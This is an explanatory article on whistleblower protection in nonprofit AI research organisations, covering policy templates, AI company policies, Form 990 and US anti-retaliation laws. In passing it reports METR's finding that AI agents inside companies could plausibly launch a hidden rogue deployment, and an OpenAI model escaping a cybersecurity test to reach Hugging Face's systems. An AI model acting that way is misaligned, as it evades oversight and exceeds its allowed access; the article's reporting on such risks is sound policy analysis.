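# Whistleblower protection in nonprofit AI research organisations

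## Who can blow the whistle in a nonprofit AI research organisation, and on what

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone who learned of it through their work or another close tie to the organisation involved. It happens in nonprofits, which may not distribute profit to owners, as well as in companies and governments. In the last few years, some nonprofits have taken on work that bears directly on the safety of artificial intelligence. They test new AI models for dangerous abilities and advise governments, and one controls a company that builds the models. Such organisations are usually tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code in the United States and registered charities in the United Kingdom.

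An internal report goes to a recipient inside the organisation, such as a manager, a hotline or the board (the directors or trustees legally responsible for a nonprofit). An external report goes to a regulator, a legislator, a funder or the press. Most people seem to report internally first. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, by a reporter who worked on the Guardian's Snowden stories, describes sources who nearly always raised their concern informally, then tried an official channel, and only then approached a journalist. This is one reporter's experience, and people whose employers dealt with the problem would have had no reason to contact a journalist.

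Retaliation is harm done to someone because they reported a concern, such as dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting or a lawsuit. Most disputes are about whether the report was the reason for the harm. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on AI safety. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had told them they were dismissed for communicating with outside safety organisations. The third, Jasmine Wang, wrote that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, which she said she had once needed for work and could not get the IT department to remove. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns and says that all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once. The dismissals would be retaliation only if the former employees'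 account of the motive is correct.

A report of wrongdoing, however serious, is a protected disclosure only if its subject, its recipient and the person making it all meet the conditions of a law that forbids retaliation. Nigel MacLennan, a trustee and president-elect of the British Psychological Society, took concerns about the charity's finances and governance to its regulator, the Charity Commission for England and Wales. He lost his post in 2021 amid allegations of bullying, which he denies. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects "workers", which covers employees and people who have contracted to do work personally, according to BCLP's *Can only workers be whistleblowers?* (2026). MacLennan was an unpaid volunteer with no written contract. Bates Wells' *Charity trustees as whistleblowers* reports that an employment tribunal held in February 2026 that he was neither a worker nor in a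 position analogous to one, and so could not bring a claim. He intends to appeal, according to Charity Times' *Trustee who lost landmark whistleblowing tribunal ruling to appeal*.

His position is common. The Charity Commission (2025) treats volunteers and trustees who bring it serious concerns as whistleblowers, but acknowledges that people who are not workers have no statutory protection. Of the 546 disclosures it received in the year to March 2025, 251 came from people who were not employees or former employees. The following year the total rose to a record 594, and Civil Society's *Charity whistleblowing disclosures rise to record levels* (2026) reports that 39% came from non-employees. Some of these people are protected, since a contractor can be a worker without being an employee, but the figures suggest that a law based on employment excludes many people who see wrongdoing in charities.

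### The organisations

An evaluator tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often under an access agreement with the developer. The best-known example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy team. Donations provide nearly all of its funding, and a small contract from the European AI Office provides the rest. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free model access that the companies supply. Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price, and it turns down any fee that depends on the result, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication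 and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Staff at either kind of evaluator may learn of danger at a company that does not employ them.

National institutes can also be charities. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's institute for data science and AI, had an income of £45m in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government, and more than 400 employees, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Its core grant is £100m over five years. The institute is legally independent, but in July 2025 the science secretary told its chair to prioritise defence and national security. UKRI, the public body that oversees the grant, concluded in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* that "significant change is needed". In 2025 staff complained to the Charity Commission about the institute's governance and culture. The chair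 has since said there was "no substance" to the accusations, according to the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*.

At the other end of the scale, some groups are small and depend on a few grants, and some projects have no legal existence of their own because another charity hosts them. METR began as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023, according to notices in METR's *Updates*. A member of a hosted project who wants to make an internal report has to work out which organisation the report should go to. The project's leader may direct the daily work, while the host is normally the legal employer, holds the money and has the only board. Projects can also outgrow this arrangement quickly. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

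A foundation that controls an AI company is an unusual case because it does little AI research itself. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices and seems the natural place for a worried OpenAI employee to report concerns. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that it twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, found no public evidence in its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. It also noted that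 every foundation director except Kolter sits on the company's board. An employee who writes to the foundation is therefore writing to a legally separate body whose directors are mostly the company's own. Under an earlier version of this arrangement, the nonprofit's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

### What people report

Misuse of money is the easiest kind of wrongdoing to recognise. It includes theft and inflated expenses, but research groups are more likely to spend a grant on something other than its stated purpose. Many gifts to nonprofits are restricted, meaning the organisation may spend them only on what the donor specified, and a director who has to meet payroll can be tempted to borrow from one project to cover another. The Charity Commission recorded 145 reports of financial harm in the year to March 2026, up from 96 the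 year before. Such reports fit well within its legal remit, "the proper administration of charities".

Misconduct towards staff includes harassment, discrimination and bullying. Employment law usually has separate rules for these, and a charity regulator may take only an indirect interest. The Charity Commission, for instance, looks at whether trustees acted properly to protect people who came into contact with their charity, but does not investigate individual allegations of abuse.

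False or suppressed research is harder to define, since evaluators have good reasons to keep some things back. A company that lends an unreleased model expects its trade secrets to be protected, and a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could itself do harm. It helps to distinguish withholding evidence from changing a conclusion. When METR assessed internal models at four AI companies in 2026, the companies could approve which non-public evidence went into the public report, but they had no editorial control over the report. Apollo Research refuses work that would lead to its findings being misrepresented. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian government department ISED, goes further and proposes that evaluators maximise transparency by default, giving readers enough information to judge the quality and limits of a test and, where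 feasible, to repeat it. These standards are all voluntary. An evaluator that quietly drops a finding has broken a professional norm, but this becomes a legal matter mainly when someone paid for an accurate result or relied on it in an official decision.

The most distinctive reports in this field concern danger from an AI system, which may well belong to a client. In its assessment of the four companies, METR concluded (*Progress Report*, 2026) that AI agents in use inside them "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge. METR was free to publish that. If an evaluator withheld such a finding and one of its researchers wanted to tell a regulator, the researcher might have no offence to report, because the finding concerns something that could happen, and a company can often run such agents on its own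 computers without breaching any statute.

Whistleblower laws tend to protect people who report violations of existing law. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that such protections might not easily cover someone warning of a catastrophe. He thought that framing the danger as a threat to public health would help with some risks, but less clearly with others, such as AI systems that are unusually good at persuasion.

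California has made some broken safety promises breaches of law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models as measured by computing power. A developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework faces penalties, so much depends on what the company promised. Not For Private Gain argues that the framework OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 is narrower than its older Preparedness Framework and largely leaves out models that the company uses only internally. If so, an employee who saw the older rules broken on an internal model might be reporting only a lapse in company policy. SB 53 also protects some staff who report danger, but Transformer notes that it defines "employees" less broadly than SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and sets a higher threshold for the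 information it protects.

Existing regulators do not yet provide for these concerns. The Charity Commission sorted the 2024–25 disclosures under headings such as governance, financial harms, safeguarding, disputes and conflicts of interest. None of its headings covers unsound research or dangerous technology, although 85 disclosures concerned charities that sponsor or carry out research.

### How a nonprofit differs from a company

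Unlike a company, a nonprofit has no shareholders who lose money when managers hide things and who can vote or sue. Its donors and the public bodies that supervise it (the Internal Revenue Service and state attorneys general in the US, the Charity Commission in England and Wales) have the closest equivalent interest. Whistleblowers also have less financial incentive to report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them a share of the penalties it collects when their information leads to a large enough case, but it enforces securities law, and a nonprofit has no shares to sell. The OpenAI Foundation is a partial exception because the company beneath it has outside investors.

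An organisation's size affects whistleblower protection as much as its legal form does. An anonymous complaint can stay anonymous in a company of 10,000 people, but an evaluator has a few dozen staff and deliberately limits what each of them knows. Under the rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers involved in evaluating an unreleased model can see what it produces, and colleagues refer to it by an animal codename. These rules have sound security reasons, but they also mean that a complaint about a particular evaluation can have come from only a handful of people.

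Funders are also few. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for this work "unpredictable and insufficient". A researcher who reports wrongdoing to the main funder may bring down the organisation along with the wrongdoer. Colleagues know this, and that pressure can keep people quiet even if nobody threatens them.

Nonprofit boards are often unpaid and part-time, and depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the organisation. Besides paid staff, these organisations usually have volunteers, visiting researchers and fellows on stipends, whose legal status depends on what, if anything, they signed. A fellow may see the same information as an employee but have a much weaker claim to protection.

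### An invented example

A hypothetical US nonprofit that evaluates AI models has 30 staff and an annual income of $6 million. One foundation provides $3.6 million (60%), and the rest includes a federal grant and a contract with an AI company whose models the nonprofit tests. If the foundation withdrew, income per staff member would fall from $200,000 to $80,000, which would have to cover rent and computing as well as salaries.

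A researcher there discovers that grant money has gone to a project the grant does not cover, and that a report on the AI company's model understates a dangerous test result at the company's request.

The misspent grant is an ordinary financial matter with an identifiable victim. If the money was federal, the government has a claim on it; if it came from the foundation, the evaluator has broken the terms of a restricted gift. The accounts will show where the money went. The softened result involves both suppressed research and a warning about danger, and nearly everything about it can be disputed. The company may say that it corrected an overstatement, the evaluator's director may say that the wording was a fair scientific judgement, and the contract may give the company a right to comment on drafts. The raw results that would settle the question are confidential and belong to a client that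 has never employed the researcher. Perhaps four or five people have seen them, so the researcher could hardly report the change anonymously.

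## What written whistleblower policies say, and which AI nonprofits publish one

The researcher in the invented example would probably turn first to the evaluator's own whistleblower policy, its written rules on how to report a concern, who investigates it and how the reporter is protected. A 30-person organisation is unlikely to have drafted such rules from scratch, because templates are free. One of the more careful templates is the sample text in *Whistleblower Policy* (2009) by the Form 990 Policy Series Group, California lawyers who advise nonprofits. The sample is about two pages long and comes after eight pages of commentary. ASAE's *Whistleblower Policy*, a template that the law firm Venable wrote and the American Society of Association Executives distributes, is looser.

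Both templates work best when the person who receives a complaint, the person who investigates it and the person it concerns are all different. In a group of 30, these roles often overlap.

### A model policy, clause by clause

The lawyers' sample covers full-time, part-time and temporary staff, volunteers, contractors, officers and directors, a wider group than much employment law protects. A similar policy would have covered Nigel MacLennan, the unpaid trustee who could not bring a claim in a UK tribunal. ASAE's version covers only employees, including temporary and contract staff, so an evaluator that copied it would leave out unpaid fellows and most of its board. Neither text covers donors, former staff or a client's employees, any of whom might learn of a misspent grant. It is unclear whether even the lawyers' wording covers a visiting researcher paid by a university. The lawyers also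 warn that volunteers are unlikely to see a policy that appears only in the employee manual.

Under the sample policy, people may report "illegal practices or violations of policies of the Organization". Moving federal grant money to another project would probably qualify on one ground or the other. Softening the test result probably broke no statute, so the researcher would have to find an internal rule that the change violated. The policy covers the report if the board has adopted a written rule that clients may not alter conclusions, but the researcher may have nothing to report if that rule exists only as a habit. An evaluator can therefore widen its whistleblower policy considerably by also adopting a research integrity policy.

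ASAE's list ends with anything that may "otherwise amount to serious improper conduct", which could include the softened result. But ASAE leaves employment matters to the usual channels, such as a supervisor, human resources or the chief executive, and at a 30-person nonprofit the director may fill all three roles.

Neither template mentions danger. The sample requires grounds for believing that a violation "has occurred", and a warning that an AI model could help someone carry out an attack does not fit that wording. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, scores AI companies' policies in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). Its criteria suggest what a clause written for AI might add. They include protection for people who report breaches of a published safety framework, intentional deception of external evaluators, or the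 suppression of safety test results. An organisation that evaluates AI models could adopt the last criterion almost unchanged.

Both templates protect only honest reports. Under the lawyers' sample, a reporter must act in good faith and have reasonable grounds. This standard is manageable for the grant, where the researcher can point to a ledger, but harder to meet for the test result, because the director can answer that the new wording was a fair reading of the data. The reporter need not be right, but someone has to decide whether the belief was reasonable, and in a small organisation that may be a close colleague of the accused. The ASAE text adds that "malicious allegations may result in disciplinary action" but does not define malice. A researcher who has quarrelled with the director for months could report a real problem and still look malicious. In their commentary, the lawyers suggest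 disciplining only people who intentionally make a false report, a test based on what the reporter knew, regardless of personal dislike.

Under the sample policy, reports go to a Compliance Officer. A nonprofit of 30 people will rarely employ one, and the lawyers accept that the executive director, another officer or a board member may take the role. At the invented evaluator, the natural choice is the head of operations, who runs payroll, allocates grants and may have moved the money. The policy sends any report about the Compliance Officer to someone else, such as the board or its audit committee, but makes no such exception for a report about the Compliance Officer's boss. If the director ordered the transfer, the report would still go to the head of operations, who works for the director.

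The commentary's suggestion to name one senior manager and one board member as recipients is better, but the sample text omits it, so an organisation that copies only the sample will miss it. ASAE's template has a blank for a single contact, and its only alternative for a complaint about that person is an anonymous hotline. Melanie Herman, who runs the Nonprofit Risk Management Center, described a more workable arrangement in The NonProfit Times' *Most Nonprofits Don’t Have Whistleblower Policies*. A hotline sends every report about a senior executive or a director to one designated board member, unless the report concerns that member or the reporter objects to them. A small evaluator could do the same for the price of a hotline subscription.

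Neither template names anyone to receive a complaint about the whole board, such as one alleging that the directors approved softened wording to keep a contract. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) includes "outside parties" among the possible recipients when it describes a whistleblower policy, and the lawyers mention hiring an outsider as Compliance Officer, but their sample names no outside recipient.

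The sample policy encourages people to give their names, but offers a drop box, a postal address or a hotline to those who would rather not. The organisation promises to keep reports confidential "to the extent possible", except where the law requires it to identify someone or an adequate investigation needs a name. The NonProfit Times cites figures from NAVEX Global, a company that runs hotlines, showing that 57% of reports in 2018 were anonymous, down from 65% in 2009. But an anonymous report about the raw test results would still point to the four or five people who saw them. The lawyers suggest that small organisations ask their outside auditor to take complaints and pass the substance to the board without the name. This would work for a complaint about the grant, which many people might have noticed and an auditor can trace, but not for one about the test results, because the substance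 would give away the source.

Anonymous reports are also difficult under ASAE's template, because the organisation weighs how likely it is to confirm them "from attributable sources". Here the only such sources are the same four or five people, including whoever changed the wording. A small evaluator might do better to admit in its policy that some reporters will be easy to identify, and to focus on how they are treated afterwards.

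The Compliance Officer must investigate promptly and report in writing to the board. The sample lists optional steps, including interviews, a document review and help from an auditor or lawyer. These steps suit financial wrongdoing well. But to judge whether a test report understated a dangerous ability, an investigator has to read the test logs and know what a fair summary would look like, and the people who know that wrote the report. An outside expert could do it, but probably only with the client's consent, because the logs are confidential.

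The ban on retaliation protects people who report "in accordance with this Policy", so it does not cover a researcher who writes instead to the foundation that gave the grant or to a regulator. Anyone who suffers retaliation is supposed to report it as a new violation through the same channel. The organisation may dismiss the person responsible, but a board will hesitate to dismiss a director if the organisation might lose its main grant as a result. Retaliation can also look like ordinary administration, as when a director allows the grant funding the researcher's post to lapse. The clause binds only people inside the organisation, so it does not stop a funder or another laboratory from quietly deciding against hiring the researcher.

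Breaking the promise may have no legal consequence either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, reviewed OpenAI's rules in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). According to the review, an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if it explicitly says so and the employment contract does not disclaim them. American technology companies commonly employ people "at will", which lets them dismiss staff without giving a reason. Neither nonprofit template mentions enforceable rights.

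Under the lawyers' sample policy, the board receives a written report of each investigation, and the organisation may keep a file on every complaint and its outcome. ASAE's audit committee receives a report on each complaint and another on the action taken. ASAE's template is also better on replies, because a reporter can learn within two weeks how the organisation will deal with the matter, how long it expects to take and, if it will not investigate, why not. The lawyers explain that someone who hears nothing back is more likely to take the concern outside the organisation. For a small evaluator, the written record is probably the most valuable clause, because it costs almost nothing and makes it hard for directors to claim later that nobody told them.

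The lawyers repeatedly advise organisations to adopt only what they can keep doing. They think a policy nobody follows could be worse than none. By that standard, a one-page policy naming two real people would serve a 30-person evaluator better than a borrowed ten-step procedure.

### Why nonprofits adopt one

Most of the pressure on American nonprofits to adopt a written whistleblower policy comes from Form 990, the annual public return that larger tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS. Since a 2008 redesign of the form, the IRS has asked at line 13 of Part VI, Section B, whether the organisation has such a policy. An organisation can answer no and keep its tax exemption, but donors can read the answer, and the IRS states that such policies generally improve tax compliance.

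The instructions describe a policy that encourages staff and volunteers to come forward, promises to protect them from retaliation and identifies who receives reports. The California lawyers read this to mean that an organisation can answer yes only if its policy does all of this for both employees and volunteers. On that reading, an organisation that adopted ASAE's employee-only text unchanged could not properly answer yes, though nobody checks the text when the return is filed.

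GuideStar, a database of nonprofits, searched 329,225 returns for The NonProfit Times to find how many organisations reported having a whistleblower policy. It found that 41% reported having one, 1% left the box blank, and about 58%, or some 191,000 organisations, reported having none. The article is undated, but it mentions ongoing impeachment hearings in Washington and a 2019 benchmark report, which places it in late 2019. The count does not separate research groups from other nonprofits, and it excludes organisations that file a shorter return.

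The answer on the form is also a poor guide to how an organisation behaves. Herman cautioned that a policy does not prove that an organisation respects people who speak up, and that leaders without one might still respond properly. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation had for many years paid an outside firm to take confidential reports, and it advertised the service to new staff, on its intranet and around its offices. Its troubles in 2018 still came to light first through the press. The foundation afterwards set up a board subcommittee whose duties include providing safe avenues for complaints and supervising investigations. The case shows that an outsider could have learned little from a yes on the form. It does not show that the hotline failed, because staff may have used it before they or others went to journalists.

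New York goes further and requires a policy. Section 715-b of its Not-for-Profit Corporation Law, which the New York State Senate's *Whistleblower policy* (2019) sets out, applies to a corporation that has 20 or more employees and had revenue above $1 million in the previous fiscal year. The board must adopt the policy and oversee compliance with it. The policy must protect directors, officers, key persons, employees and volunteers who in good faith report something illegal, fraudulent or contrary to the organisation's own policies. The law also prescribes four provisions:

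- procedures for reporting violations and for keeping reported information confidential;
- an employee, officer or director who administers the policy and reports to the board or a committee of it, with the rule that directors who are also employees take no part in the board's deliberations or votes on that subject;
- the exclusion of the accused person from the board's deliberations and vote on the complaint, although the board may first ask them for background or answers;
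- distribution of the policy to directors, officers, key persons, employees and volunteers who provide substantial services, for which a notice in the office or a page on the website will do.

An organisation that already has a substantially similar policy under another law need not write a second one.

The third of these provisions improves on both templates because it keeps the accused director out of the room, but it does less about the board's dependence on that director for most of its information. Like the templates, the law does not cover a report about a dangerous model that breaks no law or internal policy.

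The invented evaluator, with 30 employees and $6 million in revenue, would meet both thresholds if it were a New York corporation. A group with 15 employees and 20 fellows on stipends would not meet them, although just as many people might see wrongdoing there. The law does not mention lawsuits by individuals, but Durand (2021), in *New York Appellate Court Recognizes Private Right of Action for Nonprofit Employees*, reports that an appellate court has recognised nonprofit employees' right to sue under it. This gives a policy required by New York law more weight than a voluntary one.

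Smaller groups have other reasons to adopt a policy. New York's labour law bars retaliation even by an employer with a single employee in the state, according to Lawyers Alliance's *New Law Whistleblower Anti Retaliation Legal Alert*, which advises organisations without a policy to consider writing one. A policy may help an employer show that it tried to comply with such laws. Pamela Davis, who heads a nonprofit insurance group in California, told The NonProfit Times that her group may require a policy before it will insure an organisation's directors and officers, depending on the organisation's size. Herman had never seen a question about whistleblower policies on an insurance application, but said underwriters routinely read an applicant's Form 990.

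### What AI companies publish

AI companies have come under more direct pressure. In July 2025 AIWI launched a campaign for them to publish their whistleblower policies, backed by more than 30 organisations and experts. AIWI's *AI Companies* grades transparency in levels. At Level 0 a company only states that it has a policy, forbids retaliation in general terms and gives a contact. At Level 1 it publishes the full policy, which AIWI says should include, for example, the people and wrongdoing covered, investigation timelines, appeals, guarantees of independence, and a clear statement that individuals can enforce the rights it creates. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports and retaliation complaints and the share of reporters who later left.

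The levels measure only openness, as AIWI acknowledges, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a bad policy, or Level 2 by publishing poor results. When the campaign began, AIWI placed OpenAI at Level 1 and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI at Level 0. One unnamed company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*.

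OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after a scandal over its non-disparagement agreements, and replaced the three-page document with a 13-page version in January 2026. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after the case closes. Staff can report anonymously through an Integrity Line, which OpenAI (2026) dates to April 2024, and the company says it has no access to data that would identify them.

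The policy is also unusual in having a separate category for AI safety concerns. When someone alleges misconduct such as fraud or harassment, an investigator interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. A safety concern goes to the Compliance team and subject experts, who ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business decision that the right people are already making, or pass it to senior leadership or a safety committee. The policy states that this process is not a formal investigation.

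Separating safety concerns from misconduct makes some sense, since safety staff often disagree in good faith and an inquiry into every disagreement would be unworkable. But it creates a problem for employees whose concern is really an accusation. The policy lists failure to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety rules, as a safety concern, but it treats an "intentional" violation of AI policies as misconduct. An employee who sees a skipped test often cannot know whether someone skipped it on purpose, and so cannot know which process applies.

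The definition of retaliation is broad and includes a pattern of isolating someone who spoke up. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how an employer accused of retaliation is likely to describe its actions.

OpenAI's January 2026 policy lets staff report concerns to an "outside authority" without telling the company first. Its examples are regulators, law enforcement, Congress and other public bodies. AI safety nonprofits are not listed, and the policy counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. OpenAI accused the three employees it dismissed in autumn 2026 of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. If the accusation is accurate, the policy would have given them little protection for that contact, however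 serious their concern. According to an appendix for the European Union, the law there may protect disclosure to the media or civil society organisations in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent.

AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier text, and judged that the new one addressed eight of them at least in part. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived. AIWI still found no assurance that staff could enforce the promises, no appeal, no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and no commitment to the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires. The lawyers' sample policy for nonprofits also lacks a separate route for complaints about leaders, but OpenAI has far more people who could receive them.

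Anthropic, another frontier developer, published a narrower document in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published safety framework, and that unpublished policies cover other misconduct. Staff can report anonymously through a NAVEX system. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, at that time Jared Kaplan, and reports about the officer go to the company's president. Judging by the title, the officer is also responsible for the framework that was allegedly breached. Anthropic has committed to monitoring and to internal and external reviews of how well it follows the policy. If Anthropic published the results, AIWI would count it as the first AI company at Level 2.

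The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 scores suggest that companies' whistleblower protections vary widely on AI-specific issues. On protection for reports of broken safety commitments, three of the eight companies scored ten and the other five scored zero. On protection for reports of deceived evaluators or suppressed results, two scored eight and the other six scored zero. Some of the zeros may reflect secrecy more than missing clauses, since outsiders cannot easily score unpublished policies.

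The company policies may also help staff at nonprofits. AIWI's first reading was that Anthropic's policy seems to let research partners and evaluation organisations use the channel, though it wanted to confirm the exact scope. OpenAI's phrase about anyone "providing services" could include a paid evaluator, but it fits less easily an evaluator like METR, which accepts model access but no fee. If the client's policy does cover evaluators, the researcher in the invented example could also report the softened result through the client's channel, which would be awkward because the client asked for the softening.

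### The AI nonprofits

AIWI and the Future of Life Institute graded companies but not nonprofits. The table below lists eleven well-known nonprofits in the field. They range from evaluators and technical safety groups, such as METR, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), to the Allen Institute for AI, which builds models, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. An organisation marked "Not checked" may have a policy and may publish it.

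| Organisation | Where it would declare a policy | Named among supporters of AIWI's call to companies | Text public, people covered, where reports go |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Redwood Research, MIRI, FAR.AI, Epoch AI, Center for AI Safety, Allen Institute for AI | Form 990, line 13 (answers not checked) | No | Not checked |
| Future of Life Institute | Form 990, line 13 (answer not checked) | Yes | Not checked |
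| OpenAI Foundation | Form 990, line 13 (answer not checked) | No | Foundation's own policy not checked; the company's is public |
| Alan Turing Institute, Ada Lovelace Institute | No Form 990, as UK bodies | No | Not checked |

A yes at line 13 of Form 990 would mean only that the organisation claims to have a written policy. Readers would need the policy's text to find out whether it covers fellows, contractors or donors, and whether it sends complaints about the director to the director's deputy.

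Staff of small organisations benefit especially from a published policy. One person AIWI interviewed at an AI company felt uncomfortable even asking about the whistleblowing procedure. Such a question might go unnoticed in a company of thousands, but in a group of 30, a researcher who asks the head of operations for a copy of the policy suggests that they may have something to report. Posting the policy on the website, which New York accepts as a way of distributing it, lets staff read it without asking, at no cost.

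The same argument applies to the nonprofits that support AIWI's campaign. The AI groups named at AIWI's launch included the Future of Life Institute, Encode, The Future Society, The Midas Project, Secure AI Project and Safer AI. Whether they publish their own policies has likewise not been checked. The campaign calls on AI companies to publish their policies but does not commit its supporters to do the same. Some of AIWI's reasons for publication also apply to nonprofits, above all that such policies contain no trade secrets and that outside criticism improves them. If a supporter kept its own policy private, companies could object that it was not doing what it asked of them.

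The OpenAI Foundation is a special case because the company it controls has a public policy. The policy's main provisions never mention the foundation. They describe the Safety and Security Committee as part "of the Company's Board of Directors", whereas OpenAI's account of its structure places the committee in the foundation. Wherever the committee sits, the policy gives employees no direct route to it, because the Compliance team decides whether a safety concern reaches it.

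## Which laws protect staff who report

If no court will enforce an employer's whistleblower policy, the researcher has to rely on legislation. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employers. Congress has added anti-retaliation clauses to laws on particular subjects, such as public contracts, tax and securities, and the states have their own rules. The United Kingdom and the European Union each have broader whistleblower laws.

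Reports about AI that fail to qualify for protection usually fail because of their subject. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss an OpenAI model that broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They find it unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and warned the government, because private-sector protections mostly cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and a warning about AI safety generally fits none of them.

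### Federal laws on crime, public money and tax

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is mostly about companies with publicly traded securities, but one of its whistleblower clauses applies to everyone, including nonprofits. That clause, 18 U.S.C. § 1513(e), makes it a crime to harm a person in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. Harm includes interfering with the person's job, and the maximum prison sentence is ten years.

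The clause protects any person, including the trustees, fellows and donors whom employment laws often do not cover. The report must go to a federal law enforcement officer, so telling the board, a funder or a state attorney general does not count. The information must also be true, whereas most whistleblower laws require only a reasonable belief. Only prosecutors can enforce the clause, so a researcher who loses a job over a report cannot use it to claim wages. It could still matter at the invented evaluator. Intentionally misapplying $5,000 or more is a federal offence at an organisation that receives over $10,000 a year in federal funds. A director who did that with the grant and then dismissed the researcher for telling the FBI could face prosecution for both.

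Staff of federally funded nonprofits get more practical help from section 4712 of title 41, the U.S. Code's *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal for disclosure of certain information*. It forbids federal contractors and grantees, and the subcontractors and subgrantees below them, to punish an employee for disclosing any of five things:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant;
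- gross waste of federal funds;
- abuse of authority relating to a contract or grant;
- a violation of law relating to a contract or grant;
- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety".

Staff can report to a member of Congress, an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog), the official who oversees the grant, or someone inside the organisation responsible for dealing with misconduct.

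Four of the five subjects concern federal money, but the danger clause, as worded, does not. That wording would protect the researcher for reporting a danger from the AI company's model even though the federal grant had paid for something else. A single grant would also protect an evaluator's employees when they report dangers they find in any of their work. A court might resist that reading because the statute is about contracts and grants, and it sends complaints to the inspector general of the agency that made the award, who may have no interest in a private company's model.

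Courts have interpreted "substantial and specific" in cases brought by federal employees, whom an older statute protects in the same terms. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. An evaluator's finding that a model gave working instructions for an attack on a power grid might well meet the standard. METR's finding that AI agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment would be harder to fit, because it does not establish how likely the harm is or when it might happen.

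METR's staff probably cannot use section 4712, because all of its funding comes from donations and a small European contract. An evaluator that avoids US government money to stay independent also gives up this protection for its employees.

The False Claims Act penalises people who knowingly obtain federal money on false grounds. Its anti-retaliation clause, section 3730(h) of title 31, covers employees, contractors and agents who take lawful steps towards a lawsuit under the Act or make "other efforts to stop" a violation. The clause does not specify who must receive a report, so a warning to the finance manager can count. It covers only violations of the Act. A nonprofit may make a false claim if it draws down grant money while falsely certifying that it is keeping to the terms, but wasting grant money is not necessarily a false claim. The softened test result would qualify only if federal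 money depended on it, for example if a government agency had paid for the test.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether section 3730(h) protects people who have already left their jobs. Debbi Potts resigned from a college run by a nonprofit, the Center for Excellence in Higher Education, and later complained to its accreditor. The Center sued her, and in 2018 the Tenth Circuit, which covers several western states, held that the clause does not protect against retaliation that begins after the job ends. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit ruled the opposite way in the case of David Felten, who alleged that a Michigan hospital had blacklisted him. The disagreement affects AI researchers more than most people, because someone who leaves one evaluator is likely to apply to another whose director knows their old boss.

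Since 2019, section 7623(d) of title 26 has protected employees who report suspected underpayment of tax or breaches of the tax laws. They can report to the IRS, the Treasury, the Justice Department, Congress or a supervisor. This protection is useful in nonprofits because the conditions of tax exemption are themselves tax law. For example, overpaying a founder can trigger a tax on the excess, and a section 501(c)(3) organisation may not campaign for a political candidate. Reporting that an organisation falsely claimed on line 13 of Form 990 to have a whistleblower policy might also be protected, since an officer signs the return under penalty of perjury.

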